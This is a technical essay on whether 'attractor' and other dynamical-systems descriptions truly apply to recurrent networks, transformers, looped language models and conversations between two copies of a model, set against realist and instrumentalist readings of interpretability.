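Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. They combined four designs, two kinds of unit, three sizes and four penalties on large weights, and trained each combination from 30 random starting points. They then compared the networks using two methods. The first measured how well a linear transformation could align two networks' activity. The second compared only the layout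 of the fixed points, ignoring distances. For the flip-flop task, they started each network 100 times near each of its fixed points, recorded which fixed point it went to next, and drew these transitions as arrows in a diagram.

The distances varied systematically with the design and the kind of unit. In one comparison, trained networks were more like untrained networks with the same kind of unit than trained networks with a different kind. The arrows varied much less. On the flip-flop task, networks of every design had eight stable points and saddles that routed activity between them.

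This is close to what a structural realist would hope for. Translating the tent map into the logistic map also preserves the layout of fixed points, but not distances. But the agreement had limits. Maheswaranathan and colleagues counted very slow points as fixed points and discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, though these were fewer than 10%. On a task like Mante's, all the designs had approximate line attractors, but simple networks held the running total in one persistent pattern, while more elaborate designs spread it over many.

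If so many networks develop attractors, perhaps the task requires them, and a brain that does the task should have them too. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, tested this by training networks to differ from one another. They trained one network in the usual way, then trained a second on the same task with a penalty whenever its activity could be used to predict the first network's activity. The penalty left out the part of the activity that directly drives the outputs, since any successful network needs that. They then trained a third network with a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

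On the flip-flop task, the ordinary network had its eight attractors. The second network had no stable fixed points for the memories and kept them in ongoing oscillations. The third had an unstable fixed point at each place where the ordinary network had an attractor. The second and third networks produced slightly less tidy outputs than the ordinary one. They also behaved differently from it under unfamiliar conditions, so they were not copies of it. The third, for instance, performed somewhat better than ordinary networks under heavy noise.

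So one cannot infer from a network's success at the task that it has attractors. Ordinary training favours simple solutions, and the simplest solution to a memory task is to have states that do not change over time. But training alone sometimes produces a variety of solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes tasks on which networks with identical settings fell into a handful of qualitatively different classes, and *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for one task in networks that switch between rhythms.

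Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, suggest why a brain might use one solution rather than another. They examined a simple task in which a network receives a number and must output it after a delay. If the main aim is to keep the weights small, the best network has a single pattern of activity that barely decays, like the unit with a weight of 0.99. If the main aim is to keep activity low, the best networks resemble a pure chain, in which each link passes the signal to the next and no activity persists by itself. The signal stays faint until it is amplified just in time for the output.

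The chain-like networks pose a problem for dimension reduction. Disturbing the most active patterns did not affect the output most, because the chain amplifies a small early disturbance along with the signal. A researcher who kept only the largest components would therefore discard much of the activity that affects the output. The chain also amplifies noise, so the least active networks were the most vulnerable to it. Qian and Pehlevan found that a compromise between low activity and resistance to noise best matched recordings from an area of premotor cortex.

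### Attractors that were not in the source

Neuroscientists also fit recurrent networks to recordings, rather than training them on a task, so that the networks reproduce the measured activity. They then look for attractors in the fitted networks. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on two artificial circuits whose workings were known. Both circuits kept a running total of an input. One was a line attractor, and the other was a chain with extra connections from every link to the last link.

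They recorded 5% of the units in each circuit and fitted each recording with a standard model that had five hidden variables. Both models matched the recorded activity very well and contained a line attractor, although the chain itself did not have one.

A chain of 100 links shows how the mistake arises. If each link passes a pulse to the next after one step and also drives the last link, the last link stays active for about 100 steps. But a chain of five variables can hold a pulse for only about five steps, so a small model can reproduce the long activity only if it contains something that persists by itself. The model therefore has a line attractor because it is small, whether or not the circuit has one.

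Qian and colleagues used a score that Nair and colleagues had introduced in their work on aggression in mice. It is based on how much more slowly the slowest pattern decays than the next slowest, and a ratio above 2 counts as a sign of a line attractor. The ratio was above 64 in both of the models Qian and colleagues fitted. This doesn't show that Nair and colleagues were wrong, since Qian and colleagues also found that the method correctly recovers real line attractors. But if the method finds a line attractor whether the circuit is a line attractor or a chain, that finding is no reason to prefer one to the other. With networks whose units respond nonlinearly, fitted models could even have stable states and repeating cycles that their sources lacked.

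Better data help, but they may not be enough to show that a model has recovered the true dynamics. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows that reconstructions from a very sparse sample of neurons can be very inaccurate even when the form of the equations is known, and recommends much larger recordings. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested whether models trained on a nerve cell's current and voltage recover the hidden variables and dynamics of the 1952 equations. Training on additional currents made the fitted models vary less but did not establish that they had recovered the dynamics. Agreement among fitted models is therefore a poor substitute for comparing them with the original equations. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues more generally that many incompatible mechanisms can produce the same relationships within the range of the data, so successful prediction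 is not enough to identify one.

That argument applies to observation within a limited range, and interventions can take a system outside it. Vinograd and colleagues intervened by stimulating the aggression neurons in mice, and found that the effects of successive pulses added up and lasted. This is much better evidence for a line attractor than a fitted model is, but it doesn't by itself exclude a long chain, because pulses that enter at the start of a chain can also add up and last for a while. Excluding a chain would require stimulating different points. A pulse that enters a chain halfway along lasts only half as long, whereas the lasting effect of a pulse on a line attractor depends only on the part of the push that lies along the line. They also found that the neurons contributing to the line tended to excite one another, which favours a line attractor because a chain needs no such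 mutual excitation.

Information about wiring can also correct a fitted model. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes models fitted to a simulated zebrafish whose true circuit was known. One model could use any connections. It relied on feedback within one group of neurons, although in the true circuit that group depended on input from another. When disturbed, the model oscillated in ways the simulated fish did not. Another model was given the list of connections that existed between the two groups, but not their strengths. It recovered the pattern of strengths, including which connections were excitatory and which inhibitory, and after a disturbance it closely followed the path of the true circuit.

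## Transformers and language models

A recurrent network applies one rule repeatedly, so researchers can ask where it would settle if it ran indefinitely. Most language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has its own weights, so the same rule is not repeated from one layer to the next. Anyone who calls a transformer a dynamical system therefore has to define a time step first.

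### One update and three clocks

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an activation vector. Every layer then changes these vectors in two stages, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes out as equations. In the attention stage, the vector at each position takes in information from earlier positions. In the feed-forward stage, the layer processes each position separately. Both stages add their results to what was already there, so the whole layer has the form

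h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

where h(l) is the state that reaches layer l and f_l(h(l)) is what the layer adds. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. A separate program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Because of attention, h has to include the vectors at all positions. The vector at one position doesn't determine its own successor, so it isn't the full state of anything. The process as a whole has at least three natural clocks:

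| Clock | State | Rule of change | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | The vectors at all positions | Different at each layer | The last layer (the 32nd in Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Token | The text so far | The same each time, apart from a random choice of token | The end of the text |
| Conversational turn | The transcript so far | The same each time the speakers alternate, with many random choices | The end of the conversation |

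The statement that a model "settles down" means different things depending on how time is measured. If time is measured in layers, it means that the processing of one token converges. If it is measured in tokens, the statement might mean that the text becomes repetitive, and if in turns, that conversations end up on the same subject. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes a model, which returns probabilities for the next token, from a system, which also includes the software that chooses a token and feeds it back. Claims that use the layer clock are about the model, while claims that use the other two clocks are about the system.

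When each generated token counts as one time step and the state is the whole text so far, the state only grows. A system that writes "hello" forever therefore never returns to an earlier state. To call its behaviour a fixed point, one has to choose a smaller state, such as the last few words.

### Attractors need a long run

An attractor is defined by what happens to nearby paths in the long run, so the definition doesn't apply to a stack that stops after 32 layers. An equally serious problem is that each layer applies a different rule. Suppose the state is a single number and each layer moves it halfway to a target, which is 4 for the first layer, 10 for the second and −2 for the third. A state that starts at 0 goes to 2, 6 and 2. One that starts at 8 goes to 6, 8 and 3. The gap between them shrinks from 8 to 1, so the paths converge on each other, but not on a resting place, because a fourth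 layer could move them both anywhere.

If the layer number is counted as part of the state, the same rule applies at every layer. But the layer number rises at every step, so no state can recur. A realist can still make a true and precise claim, such as that paths come closer together by a certain factor between layers 10 and 20, but this is weaker than claiming that the network has an attractor.

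Some researchers treat the layers as a rough version of a single smooth flow. Euler's method approximates a smooth curve by short straight steps, and *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes how a layer's update, h + f(h), can be read as one such step. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites evidence that neighbouring layers are related almost linearly and that removing many layers causes little loss. This suggests that the steps are often small, but small steps need not follow a common rule. Part of the similarity between neighbouring layers arises because each layer adds its contribution to its input. If that contribution is independent of the input and has a quarter of its variance, the values before and after will correlate at 0.89, whatever the layer computes.

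In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) applied methods from neuroscience to a language model, treating its successive layers as steps in time. They ran 1,000 passages of text through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the residual stream at the last token before each attention and feed-forward stage, which gave 64 successive states of 4,096 numbers each. Most of the 4,096 units kept similar values from one state to the next, with correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. The distance between successive states grew towards the final layers.

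Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's value against its rate of change from layer to layer. The curves made 10.74 rotations on average, compared with about zero when the order of the layers was scrambled. They compare these curves to unstable periodic orbits. But anything that rises and falls will circle in such a plot, because the curve moves right while the rate of change is positive and left while it is negative. A number that takes 63 independent random steps of similar size makes about 11 rotations by this measure. Scrambling the layers destroys the link between a value and the direction in which it is changing, so the scrambled controls can't rule this explanation out, and the rotation count is no evidence of orbits.

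Fernando and Guitchounts's intervention is more informative. They moved the state to points on a grid in the plane of its first two principal components, then followed it through the next twelve stages. States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the normal path, while those moved at layer 0 or layer 31 often ended up far from it. They cautiously call this "akin to a pseudo-attractor". Each replacement was drastic because it kept only two coordinates and set everything else to its average, and they accept that a model might respond differently to subtler changes. The test also followed the return only in the plane. It supports the claim that the model recovers from certain large disturbances in the middle of the stack, which is interesting even if the behaviour isn't called an attractor.

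### Running the same layers again

A few language models do apply the same layers repeatedly. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers prepare the input, a block of four layers runs as many times as the user likes, and two more layers produce the output. With 32 repetitions the text passes through the equivalent of 132 layers. The repeated part follows

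s_i = R(e, s_(i−1))

where s is the state, R is the block and e is the prepared input. The state starts from random numbers, and the block receives e afresh each time.

A toy example shows why e has to be added at every step. If the rule is "halve s and add e", the state settles at 2 when e is 1 and at 6 when e is 3, wherever it starts. With halving alone, every state goes to 0 regardless of the input. Adding e at every step therefore lets a single block have a different attractor for each input.

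Here one can look for fixed points directly by running the block for longer. Geiping and colleagues measured how far each token's state was from its state after 128 repetitions. The states for many tokens converged. Others circled, such as the one for the "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette, and a few kept drifting in one direction. The same patterns appeared from different random starting states. Training didn't directly reward convergence, but it varied the number of repetitions at random, which favours states that give good answers whenever the loop stops.

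Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model could use the drifting states to count repetitions, but they report no intervention to test this guess.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared this model with three others on 256 school-level maths problems. Three of the four quickly approached the state they had after 128 repetitions, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. Every path must reach its own 128th state, so the evidence for convergence is how early the distance to that state levels off. In Geiping and colleagues' model, nearly all tokens reached a fixed point, so the tokens that circled were exceptions.

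Ouro doesn't receive its input again at each repetition, which may partly explain the drift. Blayney and colleagues found that, in untrained models, no design was stable without the repeated input, and designs that rescale activations as Ouro does were unstable even with it.

They also found that each layer inside the block settles at its own fixed point. For example, a block might have two layers, the first of which adds 3 and the second of which halves the result. A state that starts at 3 goes to 6 and back to 3 with each repetition of the block. An observer who checks the state once per repetition correctly sees a fixed point, and one who checks after every layer correctly sees a cycle.

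### From token to token

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) measured time in tokens and recorded GPT-2-medium, a small, older model, while it wrote 256 tokens at a time. They compared five conditions, with 15 trials each: prompts that called for reasoning, prompts that called for repetition, reasoning prompts with very random sampling, and reasoning prompts with each of two kinds of damage to the model's upper layers.

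They combined two measures from neuroscience into a single index. One estimates how long fluctuations in an activation persist. The other is metastability, which Kelso helped bring into brain science. They computed a phase for each of 128 recorded channels, much as one does for a wagging finger, then measured how well the phases lined up at each token and how much this alignment varied over the text.

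The index averaged 0.41 for reasoning, about 0.19 and 0.17 for the two damaged versions, −0.19 for random sampling and −0.58 for repetition. Of the comparisons with reasoning, only the one with random sampling remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The reported means and standard errors for reasoning and repetition imply a t-statistic of about 8, but the paper gives 2.48.

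The trials overlapped, and Ugail and Howard infer continuous variation, although the word "regimes" may suggest separate modes. They warn that the conditions also differed in vocabulary and predictability, so one can't attribute the result to reasoning as such. They also stress that one can't infer anything about subjective experience from the index.

The index also calls for caution because the recordings came from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10, whereas the damage was in the top four of the model's 24 blocks. Within one step, activity passes only upwards, so the damage could reach the recorded blocks only by changing which tokens the model wrote. Random sampling acts after the last layer, so it too could affect those blocks only through the tokens. Given identical text, the recorded activations would therefore have been identical in all five conditions. The index describes the text as the lower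 half of the model processes it, which may be a useful summary but doesn't show a change in how those layers work.

### Two copies in conversation

The best-known "attractor" in a language model appears on the slowest timescale, over the turns of a conversation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model that had no task. Most turned to consciousness, then to gratitude and spiritual themes, and some ended in emoji or near-silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of test conversations in which the model had a task or role.

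Anthropic illustrated the pattern with excerpts and word counts but did not define a state space. The full transcript can't serve as the state because it never returns to an earlier value. The activations at the end of each turn might work, as might a score for the topic of each message. The choice affects what counts as being near the attractor or returning to it.

Suppose we label each turn of a conversation "ordinary" or "spiritual". If an ordinary conversation has a 5% chance of turning spiritual at each turn and never switches back, 79% will have switched after 30 turns. If the chance is 6% and spiritual conversations have a 1% chance of switching back at each turn, 76% will be spiritual after 30 turns. We could hardly tell these two models apart from a couple of hundred conversations. But in the first model every conversation eventually becomes spiritual and stays that way, while in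 the second, conversations keep switching back, and in the long run about a seventh are ordinary at any given turn.

Experimenters could test this by disturbing the conversation, as they did with finger movements and with mice. They could insert an unrelated message at turn 20 and measure how often and how quickly the conversation returns to its usual themes. Varying how far the messages are from those themes would show whether distance matters, as van Gelder's narrower sense requires. Without such tests, "attractor" is a vivid name for a tendency. The tendency is real, and the 13% figure is useful because those conversations began on other topics, but most of them did not reach the usual themes within 50 turns.

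Even complete knowledge of the model might not easily explain the pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that groups of interacting AI agents, like flocks of birds, can have properties that are poorly explained by studying each agent individually.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

Computational mechanics offers a principled way to choose the state, which the conversational attractor lacks. The physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues developed it to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It treats two histories as the same state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The state can then be what the text so far implies about the text to come, rather than the ever-growing text itself.

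Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, explain the idea with a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who knows this but joins at an unknown moment has to work out what comes next. At each digit, the observer multiplies the probability of each hidden state by its chance of producing that digit, moves the result on to the following state and rescales so that the total is 1. In symbols,

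η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

where η is the list of probabilities, T(x) is the table of chances for digit x, and the bottom line is the total. If the digits 1, 0, 0 arrive, the beliefs change as follows:

| Digits so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
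| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first and third rows give the same forecast for the next digit, but they are different states because one more digit will reveal where the process is in the third row but not in the first. Each belief is a point in a triangle, and each token moves the point, so this is a dynamical system that takes tokens as input and advances one step per token.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and looked for the beliefs in the residual stream. For one process, called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal in the triangle. A linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the triangle closely reproduced the fractal. The map also worked on activations not used to fit it, and its accuracy improved gradually over training. When they shuffled which belief went with which text, the fractal collapsed.

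Mess3, though it makes the most striking picture, is weak evidence that the network encodes more than its next-token forecast. Beliefs and forecasts are linearly equivalent in that process, so linear probing cannot show which one the network encodes. A second process gives stronger evidence because many of its 36 distinct beliefs share the same next-token forecast. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between forecasts (R² of 0.31). The beliefs could be read only from all the layers together, not from any single layer.

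The process that produced the data determines the geometry of the beliefs, and any perfect predictor has to keep the relevant distinctions somehow, so finding the beliefs in a good predictor is not very surprising. Their linear form is a discovery about training. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so, as with the memory networks that had no attractors, success at the task doesn't determine the form of the solution.

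### Reading a state and using it

Reading a belief from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. A network could keep a perfect copy of the belief in a few units whose outgoing weights are all zero. A linear map would find the copy, but deleting it would not change the network's output. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether their transformers use the represented beliefs to carry out Bayesian updating.

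Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, set three conditions for calling a pattern of activations a representation. The pattern must carry information about some property. The network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, so that inserting the pattern for another case makes the network err in the predicted way. Reading the property out of the activations addresses only the first condition, and the other two require interventions.

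Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, carried out such interventions on six ready-made language models. (Shai is a coauthor, so this is not an independent replication.) They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of them newly invented, and looked for beliefs late in each sequence. The best linear readout for each combination of model and process had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

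The readouts were fitted on 1,000 positions. In one of the models the activation vectors had 4,096 dimensions, enough to fit any labels perfectly on that many positions, so only accuracy on the other 4,000 positions is evidence. In one control, readouts of shuffled beliefs failed almost completely on those positions. But in another, readouts did surprisingly well on sequences with little or none of the process's structure, so some of the apparent geometry doesn't depend on the model having followed the process.

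Balcells and colleagues then replaced the encoded belief at the last ten positions. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the models' forecasts changed to those the new belief implied, while random beliefs had no such effect. If they made the change too early in the stack, later layers often restored the original forecast.

It is less clear which part of a belief the models used. A belief includes the next-token forecast, so the intervention might have worked only by changing that forecast. Balcells and colleagues also changed beliefs in directions that don't affect the immediate forecast, and could detect the effects in later layers, but it is not known whether this extra information affects later predictions. The models' outputs suggest that some of it goes unused. For the typical process, one model's forecasts were only about as accurate as a rule based on the last three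 to five letters, although its activations contained enough information to do better.

In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues trained transformers on the joint behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other. The transformers encoded beliefs about the two agents in separate parts of the residual stream. If each agent has three hidden states and one agent can take three actions, separate beliefs need only 10 dimensions, whereas a joint belief needs 26. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent, the forecasts moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. Partial replacements had intermediate effects, as expected if distance between beliefs matters. This is close to van Gelder's narrower sense of a dynamical system, though the researchers could not steer every process they tried this way.

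Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any joint process can be described as two agents in feedback, so the existence of such a description is not evidence about the data or the network. The evidence that this network divides its state in two comes from the separate parts and the separate interventions. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) similarly requires proposed states to predict transitions in new data and to have specific effects when changed. It also compares them with an untrained transformer, a sensible precaution because flexible maps fit untrained networks well.

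### Do networks contain explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a realist view of mechanistic interpretability. They hold that a network that generalises has learned some structure in its training data, and that its internal computations are an implicit explanation of its behaviour. They call the ideal version of this explanation the "ur-explanation" and argue that each network has only one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to extract it.

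An explanation is behaviourally faithful to a network if it gives the same outputs. It is *explanatorily* faithful, over some range of data, to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. Equations that predict a copier's output without mentioning its image file would be only behaviourally faithful.

The stricter standard is a good one, but it leaves two problems. First, comparing a step of an explanation with an activation vector requires a mapping between them, and a flexible enough mapping can align almost any algorithm with almost any network. Second, the network is perfectly faithful to itself, yet a printout of its weights explains very little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that a good explanation must be short enough for people to understand, and they accept that the best one depends partly on what the interpreter already knows and wants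 to do. The claim of uniqueness then applies to what is in the network, not to people's explanations of it.

Van Gelder's division between claims about nature and claims about knowledge applies here too. The claim that networks contain explanations is about their nature, while the claim that people can grasp those explanations is about knowledge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the second claim separately, as a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. They argue that interpretability research needs this conjecture, but not that it is true. A network could be full of structure that no human concept fits, much as Jaeger thought minds might be dynamical systems that no available mathematics could describe.

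In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that each network has one true decomposition into parts. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activation vectors into simpler "features". Depending on the researcher's settings, one feature may split into several finer ones, which researchers often treat as a failure to find the real features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists don't ask whether an animal really consists of organs or of cells. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention.

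A realist can accept several decompositions of one network, just as a realist can accept both analyses of Beer's simulated agent. Williams and colleagues' view becomes instrumentalist only where they play down how well a decomposition matches the network's real structure. But a decomposition that keeps supporting new interventions presumably does so because it matches something in the network. If two decompositions predict different results from the same intervention, saying that they serve different purposes does not resolve the conflict.

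Williams and colleagues also discuss attempts to find what a language model "believes", in the ordinary sense of what it takes to be true. They cite the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a state that can be read from a system is a belief only if the system uses it, and that states can be more or less belief-like. By that standard, a probability list in the residual stream may help a network predict letters without being a belief in the ordinary sense.

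### Untested conditions

The realist and instrumentalist readings differ in practice when someone wants to predict what a model will do in an untried situation. If a description only summarises past behaviour, its success gives some reason to expect the same behaviour in similar conditions, but no reason to expect it elsewhere. Ugail and Howard's index is a summary of this kind, and at present the conversational attractor is too. One can use either to guess how the next few conversations of the same kind will go, but not what will happen with a different partner or a different model.

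A description that has survived interventions supports more inferences, but only of the kind that the interventions tested. If a repeated block has reached a stable fixed point, running it longer should not change the answer. Consistent with this, Blayney and colleagues found in preliminary tests that stable models behaved predictably when run for more repetitions than in training, while unstable models did not.

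*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats a fixed point as a sign that the model has finished reasoning, but a state can stop changing at a wrong answer, and the fixed point doesn't reveal how the model got there. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves that several standard measurements, taken after a loop has settled, place no constraint on the computation before it settled. The paper also reports on 64 trained looped transformers that all scored 100% on problems of familiar lengths. On longer problems, their scores ranged from 0% to 100%, and even models that differed only in their random starting point ranged from 10% to 95%. Knowing that a model had settled and had answered every earlier problem correctly was therefore not enough to predict its score on longer ones.

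Predicting that requires knowing what the earlier repetitions do. A realist has a reason to investigate, because realists hold that there is a fact about which procedure a model follows, and that two models with the same record can differ in it. An instrumentalist can investigate too, and would gain a better tool. But explanatory faithfulness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, always holds over a particular range of data. An account that matches every step on short problems may fail on long ones if the network does something different there, and researchers can find that out only by testing it on long problems.
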